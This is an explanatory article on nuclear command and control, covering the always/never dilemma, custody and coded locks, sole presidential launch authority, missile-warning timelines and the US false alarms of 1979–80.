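# Nuclear early warning and launch control, and the role of human judgement in near misses

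## What must a nuclear command system do, and why do its two duties conflict?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to order its nuclear weapons to fire or to keep them from firing. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first large NC3 systems in the 1950s and 1960s, as bombers and then missiles put each country within reach of the other. Nine states now have one in some form. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been false alarms of attack, including in the United States in 1979 and 1980, the Soviet Union in 1983 and Russia in 1995. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some crews with nuclear weapons had reason to fear that war had begun. Historians still disagree about why none of these episodes ended in nuclear use, and the question has drawn new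 interest as armed forces bring artificial intelligence into warning, planning and weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

The central problem of nuclear command is usually called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) described two demands on the command system. Deterrence requires high assurance that the country can always launch a credible nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack. But a single detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilisation, so the country needs equally high assurance that nobody ever uses a weapon by accident or without authority.

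Positive control covers the measures that serve the "always" side by making sure that the forces carry out an authorised order. One example is the E-6B, a US aircraft from which commanders can pass a president's order to the nuclear forces if an attack has wrecked the command posts on the ground. Negative control covers the measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, such as the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Official American texts do not always use the terms this way. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, for instance, lists "positive control" beside safety and security as a property of a well-kept weapon.

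A command system can therefore go wrong by firing when it should not or by failing to fire when it should. Feaver argues that the risk of the second error is dangerous even before deterrence fails, because an adversary who believes that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike first, and to do so early in a crisis. How much assurance this argument requires is open to dispute. Davis (2019), who wrote *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* after a career at the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, holds that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before answering a surprise nuclear attack, and that it should now put more weight on avoiding accidents and ill-informed use than it did in the Cold War.

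A coded lock on a missile illustrates how the two demands conflict. Suppose a missile unit far from the capital cannot unlock its weapons without a code kept only in the capital. A thief or a rogue officer who seizes a missile cannot readily use it. But if an enemy destroys the capital before anyone sends the code, the unit cannot fire its working missiles. Feaver calls this failing impotent, as opposed to merely failing safe.

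One remedy is to keep copies of the code elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose each site that holds the code has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 0.1% chance each year of leaking or misusing it. With one site, an attack has a 50% chance of disabling the force. With five sites that survive or fail independently, that chance falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but the yearly chance of a leak or misuse somewhere rises roughly fivefold, to 0.5%. Another remedy is to keep the code in the capital and release it when a crisis begins. This keeps the lock closed in quiet years but opens it during the weeks when crews are most frightened and information is worst.

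Not every safety measure involves this trade-off. Feaver mentions devices inside US warheads that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real delivery. A dropped warhead will not detonate, but one on its way to a target still will, provided the device is reliable. Other restrictions can defeat their own purpose. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which superiors tighten control until subordinates can no longer do their jobs. The subordinates then adopt workarounds that their superiors do not know about or do not understand, so practice at the base is less strict than the written rules.

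Political authorities wanted US nuclear forces to be ready to destroy a vast range of targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, and never to have a serious accident. Scott Sagan, who studied the forces' safety record, thought no organisation could meet both demands. He concluded that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

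### From sensor to weapon

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, divides the American system into four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending an authenticated order to the forces, and keeping control of any forces that survive. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, report that the physical system behind these functions has more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without a single design.

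In a missile attack, satellites pick up the infrared glow of rocket engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missiles later in their flight. Staff at a warning centre judge whether the satellite and radar reports amount to an attack. If they think so, the matter goes to the political decision-maker, who in the United States is the president. A decision to retaliate is sent to the forces as an emergency action message, a short coded order. Launch crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers check that the message is genuine before carrying it out. An intercontinental missile needs less than thirty minutes to reach the United States from Russia, so a president who wants to launch before the warheads land has only part of that time to decide.

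Two organisations on the American side handled most of this chain in the Cold War incidents. The United States and Canada set up NORAD, the North American Air Defense Command, in 1957, the same year they completed a line of 57 radar stations across the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. NORAD later took on missile warning, and its staff assessed whether North America was under attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), part of the US Air Force, operated the long-range bombers and land-based intercontinental missiles, while the Navy ran the missile submarines. In 1992 a joint organisation, US Strategic Command, took over responsibility for all three forces.

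Locks and authentication sit towards the end of the chain, between the decision and the weapon. They stop a launch that the president has not ordered, but not one that the president has ordered because of a false alarm, since the message is genuine, the codes are right and the crews have every reason to obey. Such a launch would be neither accidental in Feaver's sense nor unauthorised, so the usual wording of "never" does not cover it. On Davis's view, an authorised decision should also be legitimate, rational and well informed, yet most of the effort in nuclear command has gone into engineering ways to carry out whatever the president decides. Protection against a mistaken order has to come earlier, from the sensors, the people who interpret them and the time those people have.

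### Civilian control and the survival of leaders

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe a trilemma in which the third demand is civilian control. Nuclear weapons, on this view, should be under political authority to a degree far beyond what conventional weapons require. This demand goes beyond "never", because when a general fires under standing instructions from the president, the use is authorised and the weapon has worked when called upon, but no elected leader has judged the situation at hand. Officers' statements gave grounds for this worry. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of SAC told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

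If only the president may give the order, the "always" duty depends on one person staying alive and in contact with the forces. An enemy might try to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, an attack that strategists call decapitation. The United States has a legal line of succession, starting with the vice president and the Speaker of the House, but Feaver and Geers doubt that it would work fast enough. A nuclear attack could kill many of the successors at once, and few of those left would know the war plans.

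In Davis's simplified diagram, an authorised decision to retaliate requires either that leaders survive long enough to make it or that they have given commanders the authority in advance (predelegation). Predelegation makes "always" easier to meet but the other two demands harder, because a commander who can act without the president must hold everything needed to make an order look valid.

### Assertive and delegative control

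Feaver's work in the early 1990s also supplied the standard terms for how states settle these conflicts. Under assertive control, political leaders keep tight central control of decisions and often of the weapons themselves. Under delegative control, they give commanders the authority to fire, or at least the physical means. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, lists signs that let outsiders tell the two apart. An assertive state stores warheads away from their missiles, fits coded locks and writes detailed procedures for a crisis. A delegative state keeps assembled weapons in military hands, uses fewer locks and leaves more room for local judgement.

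Feaver expected two factors to influence whether a state delegates control of its nuclear weapons or keeps it centralised. The first was what he called time-urgency, the degree to which leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It grows when war seems likely and when the weapons or command posts are easy to destroy, and it favours delegation because codes and weapon assembly take time. The second was political trust. He expected civilians to feel able to delegate where the armed forces are strong but stay out of politics, and to keep tight control where there have been coups.

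India and Pakistan do not fit this pattern well. Arceneaux found that India, which has had no coup attempt since independence, keeps its warheads apart from the military's delivery vehicles and requires two codes to enable them. Pakistan, which has a history of military rule, delegates more control to its military. This is the reverse of the prediction about trust. Arceneaux argues that an army powerful enough to intervene in politics can also write the nuclear procedures it prefers, so civilians' preferences matter less than their ability to act on them. Time-urgency does not explain the difference either, because the two countries share a border and each faces a stronger rival, China in India's case.

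The comparison covers only two countries, both with secret systems, and its verdict on time-urgency may be too harsh. Arceneaux measured threat and vulnerability, but Feaver's definition also included the purpose of the arsenal, which differs between India and Pakistan. India's declared policy is to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while Pakistan wants to be able to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield against an Indian conventional invasion. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, argues that this gives Pakistan a reason to hand usable weapons to its units early.

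Narang has a more basic objection to sorting states into two categories. Every state delegates at some point, because somebody at the bottom of the chain must eventually be able to fire, so it is more useful to ask when. The argument depends on the difference between authority, which is permission to use a weapon, and ability, which is the physical means. Pakistan appears to be highly centralised in peacetime but may shift sharply towards delegation early in a conflict, so a label based on its peacetime practice would miss the most dangerous moment. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, takes the same view and sorts states by when they delegate, with a middle category called conditional control.

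| Arrangement | When crews gain the ability to fire | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accidental or unauthorised use at any time | British missile submarines, which carry everything needed to launch |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Preparations look like an attack; control loosens as confusion grows | Pakistan and North Korea, probably |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis or after a nuclear attack | An enemy's first strike prevents retaliation | China, on open sources up to 2023 |

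Arceneaux judges assertive control the safest of the three for everyone else, though it disadvantages the state that adopts it. Both writers worry more about the early-crisis shift, because it gives live weapons to units with little practice in handling them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Delegation concerns which people hold control, while a separate set of terms describes how much control people have handed to machines. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) uses a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon system needs an operator to select and authorise the engagement of specific targets. A human is on the loop if the system can choose and attack targets without that input, but a person supervises it and can step in to stop it. A human is out of the loop if the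 system runs without either operator input or supervision. An autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, may fall into either of the last two classes.

The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, whether from doubt, confusion or lack of time, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. If an air-defence battery engages incoming aircraft unless its operator presses a stop button, the operator's hesitation has the same effect as consent.

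Feaver told the Senate committee that engineers could have removed people from the nuclear launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. Governments differ more over which steps must involve a person. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this narrower wording, software could do the entire assessment of an attack without an officer checking it, as long as a president then gave the order.

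## How are nuclear weapons protected against unauthorised use?

Nuclear states use several layers of protection because no single one guards against every threat. In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described four aims that a lock on a weapon might serve. His memorandum, part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), listed stopping a single deranged person, securing American legal control over weapons stationed with allies, keeping American or allied troops from firing without permission in a crisis or battle, and making a seized weapon useless to whoever had taken it. Wiesner thought each aim was technically harder to achieve than the one before. Accidents are a separate problem because they can happen without any ill will.

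### Custody and storage

The oldest safeguard is to keep weapons away from the people who would deliver them. American commanders planned to have a third atomic bomb ready for use on 19 August 1945, but President Truman told them to use no more without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, 2025, *A Sobering Duty*). Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act the following year, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took charge of the bombs. The act did not specify who could order their use (Wellerstein, 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*). It did require the agency to get the president's permission before transferring any to the armed forces, and Truman kept control by withholding it.

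Storing bombs in depots away from their aircraft makes it hard for a rogue pilot to use one, and keeps nuclear weapons out of training crashes. But bringing bomb and aircraft together takes time, during which an enemy might destroy the depot. As the Soviet threat grew, this delay came to look too risky. The weapons passed from civilian control, through a period of "split custody" in 1955–57, to Defense Department custody of the dispersed weapons by 1959, according to an official custody history available from the Nautilus Institute (2015).

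Guarded storage offers little protection if the guards change sides. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in 1961, the government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device there, reportedly to keep it out of the army's hands. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts the episode in his history of nuclear locks, hosted by Columbia University.

### Pairs and screening

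Once the forces hold complete weapons, security depends heavily on the people who handle them. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to act together for any critical step, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule guards against a single disturbed or disloyal person and catches some honest mistakes. It needs twice the staff and gives no protection against two people who collude. It also fails if either person stops watching the other. Blair (2015), a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, writes that crews regularly slept on duty in breach of the rule and that the Air Force ignored this. In 2008, three members of a Minuteman crew in North Dakota fell asleep while in possession of classified launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force took them off missile duty and cut their pay for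 two months.

Screening is meant to remove unreliable people before they reach a weapon. The US armed forces have run a formal programme since the 1960s, in which commanders and medical staff look for signs such as drug use, heavy drinking or mental illness and can withdraw a person's certification at any time. The force loses a trained specialist with each removal, and people who fear for their careers have a reason to hide their problems. Problems also go undetected for long periods. In 2014 an Air Force drug investigation led by chance to the discovery that launch officers had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, and 92 of them eventually lost their certification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*.

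Screening also works less well towards the top. General Thomas Power commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964, and Bellovin quotes a general who served under him and worried that Power, with so many weapons under his command, "was not stable". Presidents do not go through the programme.

### Authentication of orders

A crew in an underground control centre cannot see who sent its orders, so it relies on a matching code to verify them. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) explains that the American president chooses a war plan, then reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to identify himself to the Pentagon war room. The war room sends the crews an order containing the plan, the time of the strike, an unlock code and another code, which they compare with one in their safe. If the two match, the crews treat the order as the president's.

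These checks protect against an impostor or a forged message, and they take little time. Blair estimated that 400 Minuteman missiles could be out of their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would take about fifteen minutes, but if there had been no earlier rise in alert, they would first surface to confirm the order. Changing the codes takes longer, because airmen have to visit each Minuteman silo, and a visit can take 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

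The proof is weaker than it seems, however. The card identifies the president to the war room, but every code in the order comes from the war room or one of its alternates. A crew can verify that the message came from a command centre that holds the codes, but has to trust that the president really spoke to that centre.

### Permissive action links

The coded lock came out of a dispute over allies' access to American nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had placed weapons at bases in Europe for use by allied aircraft, with Americans keeping formal custody. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* describes a congressional tour that year with Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised NATO's supreme commander. Agnew saw little sign of strict American control at what was probably a West German air base. A more specific account, reproduced by Bellovin, describes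 a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons, where the only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed the lock in 1960. It let an ally hold a weapon without being able to use it. Kennedy worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged individual might use one, and he stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which covered every nuclear weapon committed to NATO, including those for American forces. Wiesner expected this to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

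The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. The locks were first called "prescribed action links", but officers thought this sounded too restrictive, so the name was changed to "permissive action links" to reassure them.

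Wiesner answered the worry about readiness by pointing out that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. Bellovin writes that the services eventually came round because locks gave them more freedom to spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control over their use.

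The Navy had better reasons than the other services for not adopting coded locks. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and carries no foreign custodians, and a message containing a code might not reach it. Until the Navy later added a coded control, American submarines relied on several keys and the participation of most of the crew. The Air Force mainly worried that a lock might stop its strategic missiles from firing in wartime. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman until a feasibility study was finished (U.S. Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

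Progress on installing locks was also slow in Europe. The lock was too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon for front-line infantry, according to a National Security Archive commentary reprinted by OpEdNews. This was a problem because front-line weapons are among the easiest to capture. In 1974, when two NATO members (probably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no locks and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons.

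### The Minuteman code dispute

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman missile. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that Strategic Air Command (SAC) installed the locks that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted, but set them all to 00000000. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that no other digit had been entered. By Blair's account, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying an authorised one, and it activated them properly only in 1977. McNamara had believed they were working and was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him the truth.

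When the House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation, the military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported. According to the fuller extract in Commonplace Facts (2020), the military added that someone must first unlock the missile, and two control centres must then command it to fire, with codes that the centres do not store.

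Blair answered with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 technical manual, the code switches on the unlocking panel stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 edition is the first to mention an unlock code that crews must dial in. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came about because SAC wanted to save money by letting one crew member sleep while the other kept watch. This relaxed the two-person rule, so SAC compensated by "removing the launch enable code" from the control centres and sending it with the launch order.

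The documents support Blair on the main point. If SAC removed the code from the control centres in 1977, crews before then already had what they needed to unlock their missiles. The denial may still be literally true, because the zeros may have been a switch position and not the code itself. The 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that the panel released when a crew member turned a switch. That arrangement would not have made the missiles any safer, because crews still needed nothing from outside to unlock them. The remaining barriers were the second officer and the second control centre. In effect, SAC had adopted Wiesner's emergency option of leaving the code with the unit and made it permanent without McNamara's knowledge.

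### Devices against accidents

Locks and codes are meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorisation. The flight-sensing devices that Feaver described to the Senate are mainly meant to prevent accidental detonation if a weapon is dropped or caught in a crash or fire. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two large bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs failed.

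American designers later aimed for a chance below one in a million that a weapon in an accident would produce a nuclear explosion. They reached this figure by multiplying the failure rates of two barriers. If each fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million. But if a fire could defeat both barriers in the same way, known as a common-cause failure, the true risk could be close to that of a single barrier.

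These devices hardly slow a launch, but they can reduce reliability. An early safety mechanism in one type of submarine missile warhead tended to break after long storage. Bellovin notes that, as a result, much of the American missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads for a time.

### Choices in other countries

Britain went further than the US Navy in trusting its crews. Its Trident submarines have no coded lock that needs a signal from London. They rely on a procedure that requires several officers to act together, so a crew that conspired to launch would face no technical barrier. When the British government considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that they would suggest senior officers might disobey orders.

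The Soviet Union trusted its officers less. A special directorate of the defence ministry looked after the warheads, and in the later Cold War the General Staff in Moscow held the codes that unblocked strategic missiles. Central control was less complete at sea in the early years. In 1962 the submarine B-59 sailed towards Cuba with a nuclear torpedo that its crew could fire without a code from Moscow.

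India and Pakistan have relied mainly on storing warheads separately, which is cheap and needs no sophisticated lock. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook for 2025 still listed all their warheads as stored rather than deployed. India may be moving away from this practice. It now has missiles in sealed canisters, which crews can move with the warhead already fitted, and missile submarines, which cannot return to a depot to collect warheads in a crisis. The institute thought that the canister missiles might carry warheads in peacetime once they entered service. Pakistan's battlefield missiles also create pressure to fit warheads in advance.

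China, long the standard example of storing warheads apart from missiles, also seems to be moving away from the practice. Gebara (2026) told a US House subcommittee that China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos and was shifting towards launch on warning. The missiles in those silos may not carry warheads, but a state that plans to launch within minutes cannot keep its warheads in a distant depot.

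### One person's order

These safeguards do not assess whether a genuine order is wise. In the United States, the president alone may order a launch, though two officers are needed to carry it out. The president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to a congressional research brief hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Blair adds that, contrary to a common belief, the defense secretary does not confirm the order either.

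Sole authority itself began as a safeguard. Truman's instruction of August 1945 took the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the military, and Wellerstein dates the formal adoption of sole authority as policy to September 1948. Civilian control is still one argument for it. Another is speed, because a missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in about fifteen minutes. A third is deterrence, because if an order needed two officials, an enemy might hope to block retaliation by killing either one, or expect the two to disagree.

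The argument from speed is strong for retaliation under attack but weak for first use, when the president can usually wait. Most reform proposals therefore deal with first use. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that earlier reforms were meant to prevent unauthorised launches, while current ones are meant to prevent an unwise first strike.

Defenders of the present system reply that officers must refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has said that the duty to obey covers only legal orders from a competent authority. Blair doubts this would work in practice, because the order normally goes from the Pentagon straight to the launch crews, and a senior commander who objected would probably be too late to stop it. Military lawyers have also already approved the standing war plans, so a disastrous order could still be legal.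 Relying on generals to disobey would also weaken the civilian control that sole authority is supposed to protect. Wellerstein thinks a president is more likely to show bad judgement in a crisis, urged on by aggressive advisers, than to go mad suddenly, as people usually imagine. A subordinate would find bad judgement much harder to recognise as grounds for refusal.

The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose the most direct way to add a second person. For first use, the defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would also close the gap in authentication, since a forged order would have to deceive more people. But both officials owe their jobs to the president, and Blair warns that the legal check could become a rubber stamp unless the government settled the legal questions in advance.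 The officials may also be hard to reach. Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers often did not join the emergency conference in time, and sometimes none did. Such delays are tolerable for a planned first strike, which can wait, but under attack the same requirement could leave the force unable to respond.

A second approach would require Congress to approve first use. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced under President Obama would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The Senate version of January 2025 went to committee, according to BillTrack50's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). Markey also proposed similar language in an amendment to the defence budget, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025). The amendment counts any nuclear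 attack as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this would also rule out launch on warning, because no warhead would have landed yet.

Blair saw two weaknesses in the Markey–Lieu approach. Congress might be too slow if an enemy strike was clearly imminent, and once it had given permission, the president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the war. He preferred a combination of measures, including a law against first use and regular briefings for congressional leaders on the war plans. Feaver was more cautious about legislation. He thought the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time, since a drastic technical fix could invite workarounds like the one SAC used with the Minuteman locks.

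The US war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made the question more urgent. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

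A second decision-maker would help least against a false alarm, because the defense secretary would have the same few minutes and the same warning reports as the president. If the reports were wrong, both would probably be wrong.

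## How does a warning become a launch decision, and how far can it be trusted?

Infrared satellites give the first warning of an attack, but they can follow a missile only while its engines burn, during the first few minutes of flight. Computers compare the exhaust with that of missiles from earlier launches. Once the engines stop, ground radars track the missile or its warheads, and computers use the measured position and speed to predict where they will land. The radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so their reports come several minutes after the satellites'.

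Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. US Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the warning system, called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). It is useful because something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. Reflected sunlight can resemble a missile's exhaust to an infrared satellite, but a radar covering the same area will find no missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). An infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust, but the United States did not yet have a network of them.

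Satellites also lengthened the warning of an attack by land-based missiles, from about 15 minutes with the radars of the early 1960s to 25–30 minutes. Without those extra minutes, it would be very hard to consult a president and still launch before the warheads land.

### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for a scenario in which Russia attacks with land-based missiles and the president decides to fire back before impact.

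| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and send the data to the command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
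| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
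| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads reach Russia |

The president gets the call, and probably the briefing, before the radars have confirmed anything. If confirmation comes at minute 15, two minutes remain to use it. In the briefing, the general has about a minute to cover the attack, the possible replies and the number of civilians each would kill.

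Some estimates of the time for deliberation are shorter than Blair's seven minutes. In his earlier article on launch authority, Blair wrote that the briefing could shrink to 30 seconds and that the president might have six minutes or less to decide. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, assumed there would be three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive.

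How long the launch itself takes is less certain. In Blair's timetable, the last silo missile leaves nearly ten minutes after the president's decision, but a year earlier he had estimated that all 400 could be launched in under five. RAND reported in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision (National Security Archive, 2019). These differences matter because a slower launch leaves the president less time to think.

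In this timetable, deciding by minute 17 matters mainly for the missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy, and for the command system that has to pass on the order. American submarines would not start launching until after the first Russian warheads had landed, and bombers would need eight to twelve hours to reach their firing positions.

Some attacks might give no warning. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets.

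### Missiles from nearby submarines

A ballistic missile from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in about 12 minutes, compared with 30 for one launched from Russia. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) calculated how much time this leaves the president. In Marsh's model, the satellites need two minutes to produce a usable report, and computers take another half minute to label it a threat. A radar confirms the launch three to seven minutes later, and the commander of NORAD then takes half a minute to assess it. After the president decides, sending the order and launching the missiles takes three to six minutes.

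These steps take between 9 and 16 minutes in total. In a 12-minute flight, that leaves the president three minutes at best, and at worst the missile lands before the steps are finished. If the missile is land-based, the president has between 14 and 21 minutes.

Even these figures overstate the time to decide, because Marsh set aside no time for contacting or briefing the president. Blair's timetable gives those steps about six minutes. If they took that long in a submarine attack, the president would have no time to decide even in Marsh's best case.

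Submarine-launched missiles also threaten the warning system itself. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full system might be available only briefly at the start of an attack. In a combined attack, the submarines' warheads could land before the president had decided how to respond to the missiles still on their way from Russia.

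### The conference ladder of 1980

In 1980, four American command posts jointly judged warnings: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. Satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three. For a submarine attack, each post could therefore compare NORAD's summary with data directly from the sensors.

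When the data suggested a threat or were merely ambiguous, the posts held a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference and counted how often the military had used each.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers | Deal with harmless events and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
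| Missile Display, possible threat | Duty officers | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat Assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Decide how to respond | 0 |

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms (2023)*, an account reconstructed from declassified documents, gives a figure of about 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year, fewer than 100 of them about possible threats. This fits 1979, which had 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats, but is too low for 1980, which had 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats in the first six months alone. Marsh attributed the rise in this period to more sensitive sensors that needed testing,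 more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Most of these conferences dealt with test launches, natural sources of heat, or a sensor that staff had just moved, and were nothing like near misses. The four higher-level Threat Assessment Conferences are a better guide to danger, and they had quite different causes. In October 1979 a spent rocket falling out of orbit looked like a missile on a coastal radar. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked threatening. NORAD's own equipment caused the other two, through simulated data in November 1979 and a faulty chip in June 1980.

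The March case shows a limit of dual phenomenology. Comparing satellite and radar data is a good way to identify a false report of a launch, but it helps much less when a real missile is on a harmless flight, because both sensors will correctly detect the launch. Officers then have to judge where the missile is going and why someone fired it.

According to Marsh, the NORAD commander graded a warning by whether more than one type of sensor confirmed the launch. If so, the commander reported high confidence and called a Missile Attack Conference. Otherwise confidence was low, and the alarm was not supposed to reach the president.

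### What is known of the present system

The best public source on later procedure is a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction keeps dual phenomenology and refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, which appear to have replaced the 1980 ladder of conferences. It also states that operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

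The instruction sets different standards for different users. Warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be unambiguous. Commanders in a war zone face short-range missiles with very short flight times, so they have chosen what is known in the instruction as "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in order to get the fastest possible warning. In peacetime, an operator in the war-zone system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, so the second check can be missing when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

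No public count of today's alarms exists to compare with the figures for 1979 and 1980. Hayes cites a report that staff at the satellite ground station in Colorado track roughly six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift. In recent wars there have been hundreds in a day.

Presidents also seem to hear of doubtful warnings more often than they used to. During the Cold War even the most serious false alarms did not reach the president, according to Blair, but by 2018 staff had notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions. He attributes this to the spread of missile testing in Asia and a habit of starting the process early, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. An earlier call gives the president more time but worse information.

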